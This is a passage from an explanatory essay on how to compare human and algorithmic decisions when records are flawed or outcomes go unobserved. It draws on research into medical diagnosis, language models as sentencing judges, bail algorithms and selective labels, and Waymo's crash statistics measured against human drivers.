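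The error therefore doesn't change whether the judge or the algorithm ranks higher when two conditions hold. First, both must flag the same number of people, because an incomplete record counts against whichever flags more. Second, an offender's chance of arrest must not depend on the factors that lead the judge and the algorithm to flag different people. An algorithm that learned from arrest records will often break the second condition, because it has learned where police make arrests as well as where people commit crimes. This gives it an advantage when arrests are the recorded outcome, and a judge who relies heavily on defendants' arrest histories will have some of the same advantage.

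Faulty records can favour humans too. If researchers use a hospital file as the answer key, and the file contains the treating doctor's own diagnosis, the doctor will almost always be scored as correct. This is a reason to investigate how the record was made. A comparison based on the record is fair only if neither the human nor the algorithm helped make it or learned its particular faults.

### Expert opinion as the answer key

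When a panel of expert doctors supplies the answer key, the panel scores 100 per cent by definition, and the algorithm can at best tie with it. Any disagreement counts as the algorithm's mistake, even when the panel is wrong and the algorithm is right. The algorithm can outscore other doctors on such a test, but doctors who trained with the panel's members and share their errors will have those errors marked correct.

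*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows how researchers can still establish, under certain assumptions, that a model beats the average member of the panel. Suppose that each expert is right with probability *a*. If one expert's being right makes another no less likely to be right, both will be right at least *a*² of the time. Two experts who are both right must agree, so the share of cases on which they agree, *g*, is also at least *a*², and *a* can't be more than the square root of *g*. For example, if pairs of experts agree on 81 per cent of cases, the average expert is at most 90 per cent accurate.

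For the model, the calculation gives a minimum accuracy instead of a maximum. The model is right at least as often as it agrees with the experts' majority vote, provided that when the vote is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the wrong one. Under that condition, a model that agrees with the vote in 93 per cent of cases is at least 93 per cent accurate, and so more accurate than an average expert who could reach at most 90 per cent.

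Xu and colleagues checked both assumptions on pictures of coloured shapes, where they knew the right answers, and both held. They then applied the method to the language models of the time. In a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, they estimated that the average annotator was at most 87.9 per cent accurate and the best model at least 91.9 per cent. They were more than 99.9 per cent confident that the model was ahead. On a smaller test that involved judging whether a text was positive or negative, the best model also appeared to lead, but they were only 62 per cent confident.

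This answers the objection for some tasks, but the assumption about the model is hard to meet in medicine. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the model would have to be right in at least half of the cases the panel gets wrong. If doctors routinely mistake one disease for a milder one, a model that learned from their diagnoses will probably make the same mistake. Xu and colleagues recommend testing the assumptions on a small set of true answers, which is possible only if true answers exist.

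### Better answer keys

The most direct remedy is to wait for an outcome that doesn't depend on the opinions in dispute. A biopsy can show whether a lump was cancer, and a death certificate can show whether the patient died. But the decision may change the outcome. If an algorithm correctly warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and treatment prevents it, the warning will look like a false alarm in the record.

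If only opinions are available, researchers can recruit a new panel and hide which answers came from the machine. The Cedars-Sinai study did not do this. Blinding prevents favouritism in either direction. It doesn't remove errors that the new panel shares with the experts in the comparison, so it helps if the panel can also see test results that arrived after the original decision.

Researchers can also use several labels with different faults. Guerdan and colleagues describe training a model on one proxy and testing it on others, much as Obermeyer and colleagues compared cost with illness. For court decisions, the labels could be any new arrest, arrests for violence and missed hearings. If an algorithm beats judges on all three, its lead is less likely to come from a fault in one label, though uneven policing could distort both kinds of arrest.

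Finally, researchers can model the error. Guerdan and colleagues separate the *prediction model*, which predicts the label, from the *measurement model*, which specifies how the label relates to the outcome that matters. Ordinary accuracy tests check only the prediction model. Every project has a measurement model, but data can't directly verify it because nobody has observed the outcome that matters. Five published methods for combining human and machine decisions assumed that the label and the outcome were identical. Guerdan and colleagues also found that only a small fraction of experiments on human-AI decisions had examined such problems.

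An established model by the statisticians Hui and Walter estimates the accuracy of two imperfect medical tests without a perfect one for comparison. Researchers give both tests to two populations with different rates of disease. Each population provides three independent proportions, such as the share who test positive on both, for a total of six. There are also six unknowns: the rate of disease in each population, and the false positive and false negative rates of each test. Researchers can solve for all six if each test is equally accurate in both populations and the two tests' errors are independent. An algorithm and a doctor could serve as the two tests, but their errors won't be independent if the same patients are hard for both to diagnose.

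A more modest approach is a *sensitivity analysis*, which works out how bad the record would have to be to reverse a conclusion. In the unequal policing example, researchers would see 40 arrests among the people the judge flagged in the first group, 20 among those the judge flagged in the second, and 70 among those the algorithm flagged. Suppose they know that police arrest half of the first group's offenders but don't know the rate in the second, *q*. They would estimate that the algorithm found 70/0.5 = 140 offenders and the judge found 40/0.5 + 20/*q*, so the judge found more if *q* is less than a third. The researchers could then look for evidence of whether *q* is below a third, perhaps from surveys of victims, instead of arguing about whether arrest data are "good enough".

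### Language models compared with judges

None of these remedies can establish the right prison sentence for a crime. Researchers could wait to see whether the offender reoffends, but a sentence is also meant to be what the offender deserves, and no later event shows how much punishment that is.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), Perry, Elyoseph and Solomon had 123 retired judges and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude sentence the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. The researchers measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, while acknowledging that nobody knows the correct one. All the models deviated less from that average than the judges did. The researchers took this to mean that the models were "closer to any plausible ground truth", and suggested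 that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

That conclusion doesn't follow, though the argument is better than it first looks. Suppose five judges give the same offender 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. Their average is 6 years, and their sentences differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always gives 5 years differs from it by only one year. If the right sentence is 6 years, the model is more accurate than the typical judge. But if the right sentence is 8 years, the model is wrong by 3 years and the judges by 2.8 on average, and if it is 10 years, the figures are 5 and 4. Both of those sentences are plausible, since one judge chose each. A model that matched the judges' average exactly could never be further from the right sentence than the judges are on average, but a model that is only close to their average could be, if the judges as a group are too lenient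 and the model is more lenient still.

The finding about consistency is stronger because it doesn't depend on knowing the right sentence. Two people who commit the same crime in the same circumstances should not get very different sentences just because they came before different judges, and the models reduced that variation. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) examined another kind of inconsistency by comparing how GPT and people judge legal cases when the order of the evidence changes. The order shouldn't affect the verdict, whatever the right verdict is. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a rule that gave every violent offender exactly five years would be perfectly consistent and often unjust.

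Researchers also disagree about what good judging is. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a fictional war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Prompts designed to make the model decide more like a judge failed. GPT-4o therefore did better than the judges if good judging means following the law as written, but worse if it means deciding as experienced judges do.

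In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) found similar rigidity in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded legal rules when told to do justice. Laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, balanced the two. These models are now old, and newer ones may balance law and justice better. But even a model that balanced the two exactly as judges do would only match the judges.

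When a legal question has a right answer, a study can show that a model does better than judges. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on a lecture that Posner gave in April 2026. In one experiment, participants had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. Judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made legal or factual errors, while the AI models applied the rules without mistakes. Posner still doubted that this made the models better judges. He said that law students also apply rules rigidly, and suggested that people wouldn't want them as judges.

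A court's past rulings are also a risky standard for measuring accuracy. Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMS on TRIAL* that language models whose predictions were more accurate also showed worse bias. One possible explanation is that the rulings were biased and the more accurate models reproduced them more closely. Having a language model grade the answers doesn't solve the problem either. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), language models sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Human examiners found that less than 40 per cent of the models' legal reasoning was accurate, and a language model that graded the same answers gave substantially different results.

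## How can decisions be compared when some outcomes are never seen?

If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court or committed a crime. Such data have *selective labels*, meaning outcomes exist only for the cases a human decided one way.

Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 700 defendants, of whom 70 offend before trial. An algorithm would also release 700, but it would detain 100 people the judge released and release 100 the judge detained.

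| Decision | Defendants | Number who would offend if released |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 600 | 45 |
| Only the judge releases | 100 | 25 |
| Only the algorithm releases | 100 | Unknown (0 to 100) |
| Both detain | 200 | Unknown, but the same for both |

The algorithm's total would be 45 plus the number who would offend among the 100 people only it would release, so the total lies between 45 and 145. It would be lower than the judge's total only if fewer than 25 of those 100 would offend, and the data contain no outcomes for any of them.

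Testing the algorithm only on the 700 people the judge released doesn't solve the problem, because a high score would show that it can rank people the judge thought safe enough to release, but not what would happen if it released anyone else. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) points out that the early psychological comparisons of experts with formulas largely ignored this problem. A hiring study, for example, might look only at people who got the job. This makes the evidence from the comparisons Meehl started less reliable, though we don't know whether the missing cases would have favoured the experts or the formulas.

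Medical statisticians have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since the 1980s. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that which patients get the definitive test for a disease depends partly on the doctor's judgement. An algorithm's accuracy among tested patients may therefore differ from its accuracy among all the patients it would assess.

### Guessing from similar cases

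The simplest remedy is to *impute* the missing outcomes by filling them in from similar people whose outcomes are on record. Suppose the 100 defendants with unknown outcomes resemble a group of released defendants, 15 per cent of whom offended. Researchers would expect 15 offenders among the 100, and the algorithm would beat the judge by 60 to 70.

This assumes that the judge had no good reason, beyond what the data show, to detain those 100 people and release others who looked the same on paper. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of judges who know that a certain gang tattoo predicts crime and always detain young people who have it. No young person with a recorded outcome then has the tattoo, so imputation makes the detained ones look safer than they are. In the example above, the algorithm's lead disappears if the true rate is 25 per cent instead of 15. *Algorithmic Decision Making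 in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that estimates for bail algorithms may be badly biased if they ignore information that judges have but the data lack.

The assumption is easier to believe when judges decide from a file alone. In a recent trial in Utah, judges made the first decision about release by reading documents in an online system, without a live hearing. *Triage Score* (2026) obtained the same documents, and so had everything the judges saw.

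Another option is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients whose neurological recovery nobody observed. This may be the best available method, but it brings back the problems of treating expert opinion as the correct answer.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

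*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) proposes a method called *contraction* that avoids guessing the unseen outcomes. It needs judges who differ in leniency but hear similar cases, as happens when a court assigns cases by rota.

Suppose that a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 such cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 120 offend, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 70 offend. Researchers take the lenient judge's 900 and remove the 200 that the algorithm rates as riskiest. If 70 of those 200 offended, the remaining 700 include only 50 offenders. The algorithm's selection therefore releases as many people as the strict judge did, with 20 fewer offenders. Every outcome in this calculation is known because it uses only people whom one of the judges released.

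But the lenient judge had already detained 100 people, perhaps for good reasons that the algorithm would have missed, so some of the credit for the result may belong to that judge. Contraction also can't test an algorithm that would release people whom even the most lenient judge detains.

### Best and worst cases

Researchers who don't want to assume anything about the missing outcomes can report *bounds*, the lowest and highest results consistent with the data. In the first example, the algorithm's releases would lead to between 25 fewer and 75 more offenders than the judge's. The width of that range is the number of people whom only the algorithm would release, so bounds are informative only when the judge and the algorithm mostly agree.

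*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains only a range of answers when judges may have private information. To get an exact figure, it has to assume, as imputation does, that people with missing outcomes would have behaved like people with the same recorded characteristics whose outcomes are known.

### New York's judges

Kleinberg and colleagues used both imputation and contraction to study bail in New York City, with data on 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the researchers used that outcome, which they called "crime" for convenience. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that this narrow legal question makes the comparison much easier than it would be for sentencing, which also involves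 retribution and deterrence.

The algorithm combined many decision trees and used age, the current charge and the defendant's criminal record. Some of the evidence against the judges doesn't depend on guesses about unseen outcomes. The judges released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 per cent. Of those released, 56.3 per cent missed court, compared with 15.2 per cent of all released defendants.

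The researchers then sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9 per cent of defendants. The next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer and had 9.9 per cent fewer missed court dates. Detaining the same number of extra people, starting with those at highest predicted risk, would have cut missed court dates by 20.1 per cent. Kleinberg and colleagues also checked whether this result was due to the lenient judges being unusually good at spotting hidden risks. If so, the people they released should have behaved better than similar people released by stricter judges, but they did not.

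The best-known figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm decided every case. If it released as many people as the judges did, 24.7 per cent fewer people would miss court. If it kept missed court dates at the same level as the judges did, 41.8 per cent fewer people would be in jail. Both figures depend on imputed outcomes for people the judges detained.

To test how much the results depended on imputed outcomes, the researchers made the extreme assumption that everybody whom the most lenient judges detained would have missed court if released. The algorithm would still reduce missed court dates by about 14 per cent or the number of people in jail by about 18 per cent, which are 58.3 and 44.2 per cent of the original gains. The reduction in missed court dates holds up well because most of it comes from detaining high-risk people whom judges had released, and their outcomes are on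 record.

This is good evidence that New York's judges ranked defendants poorly by their risk of missing court. It doesn't show what would happen if courts used an algorithm, because the simulation assumed that they would follow every recommendation. The human baseline was also judges advised by a six-item checklist, which is itself a crude algorithm. Missing court is much less serious than violence, though in the simulation the same algorithm would have reduced arrests for violent crime by 15 per cent. In a national sample of 151,461 felony defendants, where the outcome included new arrests, the simulated gains were smaller, at 18.8 per cent less crime or 24.5 per cent fewer people in jail.

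### Mistakes that private information can't excuse

A judge who disagrees with an algorithm may know something the algorithm doesn't, or may care about different things. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test for whether either explanation could account for a judge's decisions. The test examines each judge separately, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the judges, which in Rambachan's view meant assuming that they all had the same preferences and equally good private information.

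The test relies on the idea that a judge who predicts accurately and is equally strict with two groups will release people below some level of risk and detain people above it, whatever private information the judge uses to estimate that risk. So if the people the judge releases from one group miss court more often than the people detained from the other group possibly could have if released, the judge has made a mistake.

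Lenient judges' decisions can be used to estimate the largest number of detained defendants who would have missed court. Suppose that lenient judges release 95 of every 100 defendants in a low-risk group, and 10 of those released miss court. Even if the other five would also have missed court, the total would be at most 15. A stricter judge releases 80 of a similar 100, and 8 miss court. At most 7 of the 20 people this judge detained would then have missed court, or 35 per cent. If half of the high-risk defendants whom the same judge releases miss court, the judge is releasing some people who are riskier than those detained from the low-risk group.

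*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applied the test to the 25 busiest judges in the data, each of whom had heard at least 5,000 cases. At least 20 per cent of them made mistakes of this kind. The other judges may have made mistakes too, since the test allows for any private information a judge might have had. For every judge found to have made mistakes, the clearest ones involved defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk.

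The test assumes that only certain recorded facts, such as race and age, affect how strict a judge wants to be. A judge who is deliberately lenient with married defendants could fail it without predicting badly, if married defendants missed court more often. When Rambachan and Ludwig varied which facts the test allowed to affect strictness, the share of judges who failed stayed between 20 and 32 per cent.

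Even a judge who makes mistakes may do better overall than an algorithm. In an earlier draft, Rambachan (2022) compared the judges with an algorithm by the worst result consistent with the data, counting both missed court dates and detentions. Replacing the error-prone judges only for the highest- and lowest-risk defendants never made that result worse and improved it by up to 20 per cent. Replacing judges in every case made it up to 25 per cent worse under some assumptions about the harm of a needless detention. On this evidence, an algorithm can correct some of the judges' errors, but nobody has shown that it should decide every case.

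### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who received an algorithm's recommendation and could overrule it. Their data covered 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overruled the recommendation in 18 per cent of cases. For each judge, the researchers calculated the rate at which released defendants missed court or were arrested again. They compared this with the rate the algorithm would have had if it had released the same share of defendants. A judge who differed from the algorithm only in strictness would have the same rate as the algorithm.

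By this measure, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points.

These results rest on an estimate of how detained defendants would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent to estimate the misconduct rate if the court released everyone. They then repeated this for defendants below various risk scores. For all defendants, the estimate was 14.7 per cent, lower than the 15.9 per cent among the people judges had released.

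If that estimate is right, the 17 per cent of defendants who were detained were safer than those who were released, and would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9 per cent. That would be damning, but the result is imprecise. The 14.7 per cent has a standard error of one percentage point, and an error of that size changes the figure for detained defendants by about six points.

Without the line, the researchers would have to allow for detained defendants being anything from entirely harmless to certain to misbehave, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. But the line doesn't have to extend far, because some judges released nearly everyone with a low risk score. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and used worst-case assumptions after that, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than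 the algorithm. The conclusion that most judges did worse is therefore fairly secure, provided that the trend among judges reliably predicts how the people most of them detained would have behaved.

Grove and Meehl left open whether some human overrides reflect real knowledge instead of inconsistency. To help answer this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' own decisions from the recorded facts. This algorithm treats identical files identically, so judges who depart from it only because they are inconsistent should do worse than it does. The weaker judges did do worse, but the stronger judges did better, which suggests that they used relevant information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the stronger judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic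 factors such as race.

Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so luck doesn't explain the difference between judges. A court that wanted fewer errors might therefore do better to restrict the weaker judges' power to overrule the algorithm than to remove all the judges.

### Randomising the advice in Dane County

The Dane County trial used chance to avoid some of these assumptions. In each case, chance determined whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment's scores and recommendation, and the judge made the decision either way. Nobody can count the judge's errors in such a trial, because nobody knows how the people who received cash bail would have behaved without it. But Ben-Michael and colleagues proved that researchers can still measure how much the advice changes the number of errors. With invented numbers, the reasoning goes like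 this:

1. The judge decides 1,000 cases without the advice and 1,000 with it. Because chance formed the two groups, about the same number of people in each would stay out of trouble if released without bail. Call this unknown number *W*.
2. Without the advice, 70 of the people the judge releases offend. With it, 75 do. These are the false negatives, so the advice adds 5.
3. Without the advice, 630 of the people the judge releases stay out of trouble. The false positives are all the others who would have done so, or *W* − 630. With the advice, 645 stay out of trouble, so the false positives are *W* − 645.
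4. The difference between *W* − 645 and *W* − 630 is −15, whatever *W* is. The advice has removed 15 false positives and added 5 false negatives, so the judge makes 10 fewer errors.

The proof requires that the advice affect defendants only through the judge's decision. If the judge told defendants their scores and they behaved differently as a result, the calculation would be wrong. The advice in one case also must not influence the judge's decision in another. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this more plausible.

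For new crimes, the advice made no significant difference to the share of wrong decisions or to the rate of either kind of error, although the judge agreed with the algorithm 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation.

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so comparing it with the judge requires bounds. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that the judge, ruling without the algorithm's advice, disagreed with it about 284 people. The judge released 195 of them, and their behaviour is on record. The judge set bail for the other 89, and as in the first example, nobody knows how they would have behaved without it.

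Suppose that 49 of the 195 committed a new crime, which is 25 per cent, the rate in the trial as a whole. The algorithm would then have imposed needless bail on the other 146. Even if the judge's 89 extra bail orders were all needless, the algorithm would have made 57 more false positives than the judge. If none were needless, it would have made 146 more. The algorithm could have made anywhere from 49 fewer false negatives than the judge to 40 more.

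The published calculation uses both halves of the trial to narrow the range and allows for chance. It shows the same pattern for new crimes: the algorithm produced significantly more needless bail orders than the judge, with no clear difference in false negatives. The judge was preferable if a needless bail order was counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime. Below that ratio the result was inconclusive, and, as with the other two outcomes, the algorithm was not preferable at any ratio tested. The trial therefore doesn't settle the comparison for people who think a new crime is much worse than a needless bail order. They may well be in the majority, especially since some defendants pay the bail and go home.

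The researchers also looked for cases in which the judge should follow the algorithm. They found them only among defendants who had fairly high scores for missing court and committing a new crime, and a warning flag for violence. Even there, following the algorithm would reduce the share of wrong decisions by an estimated 0.4 of a percentage point only. Like Rambachan's results, this suggests that an algorithm is most useful in extreme cases.

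Finally, they gave the same few facts that the Public Safety Assessment uses to Llama 3, a language model from Meta, and asked it to choose between bail and release. It would have ordered needless bail much more often than the judge in every group they examined. Because Llama 3 is now several generations old and was given only those few facts, this result is weak evidence of how a current model would do with the whole file.

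The trial's results cover about 40 per cent of the cases enrolled, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method, not as final findings. The analysis also judges every decision by what would happen if the defendant were released without cash bail. Cash bail therefore counts as correct for anyone who would offend after such a release, even if they would pay the bail and offend anyway.

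### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Algorithm | Human baseline | Outcome | How researchers dealt with missing outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Machine learning | New York judges with a checklist | Missed court date | Imputation and contraction | Algorithm better |
| Rambachan and Ludwig | Statistical rule | New York's 25 busiest judges | Missed court date | Bounds based on lenient judges | At least 20 per cent of judges make clear mistakes |
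| Angelova and colleagues | Points score | 62 judges who saw the score | Missed court date or new arrest | Trend line across judges | Algorithm better than 90 per cent of judges |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Points score | Dane County judge without the score | Missed court date, new crime or new violent crime | Bounds from a randomised trial | Judge better if needless bail is bad enough; otherwise unclear |

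The studies also differ in a major way that the table doesn't show, which is whether the algorithm had to release as many people as the judges did. Kleinberg and Angelova and their colleagues required this, so they tested only how well each side ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations as they stood. In the 943 cases that the judge decided without the advice, it recommended bail for 344 people, while the judge set bail for 238. The published comparison doesn't rule out that the same scores with a more lenient threshold would have matched the judge or done better.

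The judges also had different amounts of information. In Angelova's city, they usually decided from a written report before a video hearing that generally lasted less than five minutes. In Dane County, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the judge often had information from a paralegal's interview with the defendant, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest. Such private information can improve a judge's decisions. The judges' skill may matter just as much. Dane County's results would be unsurprising if its judges resembled the best tenth of judges in Angelova's city.

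The simplicity of the Public Safety Assessment is a less convincing explanation. Angelova's algorithm was also a points score, and it predicted misconduct nearly as well as the kind of machine learning that Kleinberg and colleagues used. In New York, even a standard logistic regression outperformed the judges. But Angelova's city had built its own score, and a score may work better where it was developed than in a county that adopted it from elsewhere.

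The assumptions also differ, and the results most favourable to algorithms generally require the most assumptions. New York's contraction results are an exception. They require little more than the assumptions that lenient and strict judges heard similar cases and that the lenient judges were not especially good at detecting hidden risks. The results are good evidence that an algorithm could have improved on those judges' rankings between 2008 and 2013. They may not describe New York today, because a 2019 reform changed when its judges can set bail.

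Old records can't show how defendants would have behaved if the judge detained them but an algorithm would have released them. To find out, a court could release some of these defendants, for example a random sample of the borderline cases, and record what they do. Some would probably offend, and the court would have to justify that risk to their victims. But if the algorithm is right about these defendants, the court is already jailing people who would have returned to court.

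## How much data does it take to show that a machine causes fewer deaths?

Driverless cars avoid most of the difficulties that arise in courts and hospitals. A crash is a physical event, so researchers don't need expert opinion to establish that it happened. They can also observe crashes whether a human or a machine is driving, whereas when a judge detains a defendant, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. Researchers can compare humans and machines per mile driven, on the same streets in the same years. American regulators require operators to report crashes, and the cars run with nobody at the wheel, so the results describe the system as people actually use it. Injuries are frequent enough to measure, but deaths, which matter most to the trade-off argument, are much rarer.

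### The rule of three

Suppose that a fleet drives *n* miles without a death. Its true death rate may still be above zero, and the *rule of three* gives the highest rate that fits such a record:

1. If the probability of a death in any one mile is *F*, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. When *F* is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−*Fn*).
2. At 95 per cent confidence, we can rule out any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate we can't rule out is the one at which e^(−*Fn*) = 0.05.
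3. Taking logarithms gives *Fn* = 2.996, or about 3. The upper limit on the death rate is therefore about 3/*n*.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 578 million.

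Showing a modest improvement takes far more miles. If *h* is the human death rate and *a* is the fleet's lower one, the required mileage is *a* × (1.645/(*h* − *a*))². For a fleet that is 20 per cent safer than humans, the formula gives 5 billion miles, over which human drivers would average 54 deaths and the fleet 43. A count of 43 typically varies by about its square root, 6.6, and the test requires a gap of 1.645 times that, or 11 deaths. But about half the time the fleet would have more deaths than its average, and the test would miss a real improvement. Kalra and Paddock calculated that detecting the improvement with 80 per cent probability would take 11 billion miles. Detecting a 5 per cent improvement with the same probability would take 215 billion.

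Larger improvements take less data to detect. If driverless cars cut deaths by 80 per cent, a test of 578 million miles would have an 87 per cent chance of showing that they were safer than humans.

These calculations ignore everything known about a car before it is driven. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes how other researchers responded to Kalra and Paddock with Bayesian methods, which combine earlier evidence with the driving record. Suppose engineering tests lead us to think a car is equally likely to be as deadly as a human driver or 80 per cent safer. After 100 million miles without a death, the probability that it is safer rises from 50 to about 71 per cent. That is useful evidence well before 275 million miles, but someone who began more sceptical would reach a lower probability.

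### Waymo's record

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove self-driving cars safe by test-driving them before release. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. That project became Waymo, which has since driven many more miles by carrying paying passengers.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), who work for Waymo, found significantly fewer injury crashes and police-reported crashes over 7.1 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. They could not tell whether Waymo's cars or human drivers had fewer crashes with minor damage, because the human rate was too uncertain. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96 per cent lower than the human benchmark, with a 95 per cent confidence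 interval of 87 to 99 per cent, and none of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports an 85 per cent reduction in suspected serious injuries.

By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles, according to Waymo's online safety data. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study published in July, compared Waymo with human drivers from 2021 to 2024. The study was done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group that insurers fund.

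| Source | Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95 | 85–99 |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82 | 77–85 |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82 | 79–85 |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Crash that people would report to police | 64 | 203 | 68 | 60–75 |
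| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Non-fatal injury | 14 | 74 | 81 | 68–89 |

The counts in Waymo's rows are calculated from its published percentages and differences. The intervals in those rows treat the human crash rate as exact, so they account for chance but not for errors in estimating that rate.

Waymo's figure for serious crashes has improved quickly. In its data to December 2025, Waymo reported a 92 per cent reduction, or 35 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 crashes against an expected 38. Six months later the expected number had risen by 20 and Waymo's count had not changed. But Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports, and classes a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time, so some recent crashes may be missing from the count.

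The 50 million miles studied are too few to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This is higher than the national figure of 1.09 because they counted every vehicle in a fatal crash and left out freeways. At that rate, human drivers would have had about one fatal crash in 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but there is a one-in-three chance that an average human fleet would also have had none.

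At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately because it considers the mileage too small. It has three confirmed crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, not counting any crashes still classed as unknown. Waymo's rate was lower than the human rate by a statistically significant margin if no more than one of the three was fatal, but the difference could be luck if two or three were.

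The injury data still make it likely that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers were involved in about one fatal crash for every 68 crashes with a non-fatal injury. If the same ratio held for Waymo, an 82 per cent cut in injuries would mean a similar cut in deaths. The largest reductions are in crashes at intersections and with pedestrians, which are often deadly, while injuries from rear-end crashes fell by only 48 per cent. Waymo also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But reconstructions of human crashes can't reveal new kinds of crash that only a machine would cause.

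### Corrections that raise the machine's advantage

The human crash rate is an estimate, and the choices behind it can matter more than the sample size. Until June 2025, federal rules made operators of self-driving cars report almost any contact, but people usually report a crash to police only if it injures someone or causes damage above a threshold, such as $1,000 in California. After removing incidents that were not really crashes, Teoh and colleagues counted 372 driverless Waymo crashes, which is 83 per cent more per mile than human drivers had in police records.

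The researchers then read the operator's description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 64 of the 372 crashes. Counting only those 64 changed Waymo's crash rate from 83 per cent above that of human drivers to 68 per cent below it. The judgement is subjective, but it would have to be badly wrong to reverse this result, since people would have to report 139 of the 308 excluded crashes just for Waymo to match human drivers.

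Many people also fail to report crashes that they should. Federal researchers estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to compensate. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for serious-injury crashes or airbag deployments, so its figures probably understate its advantage on both.

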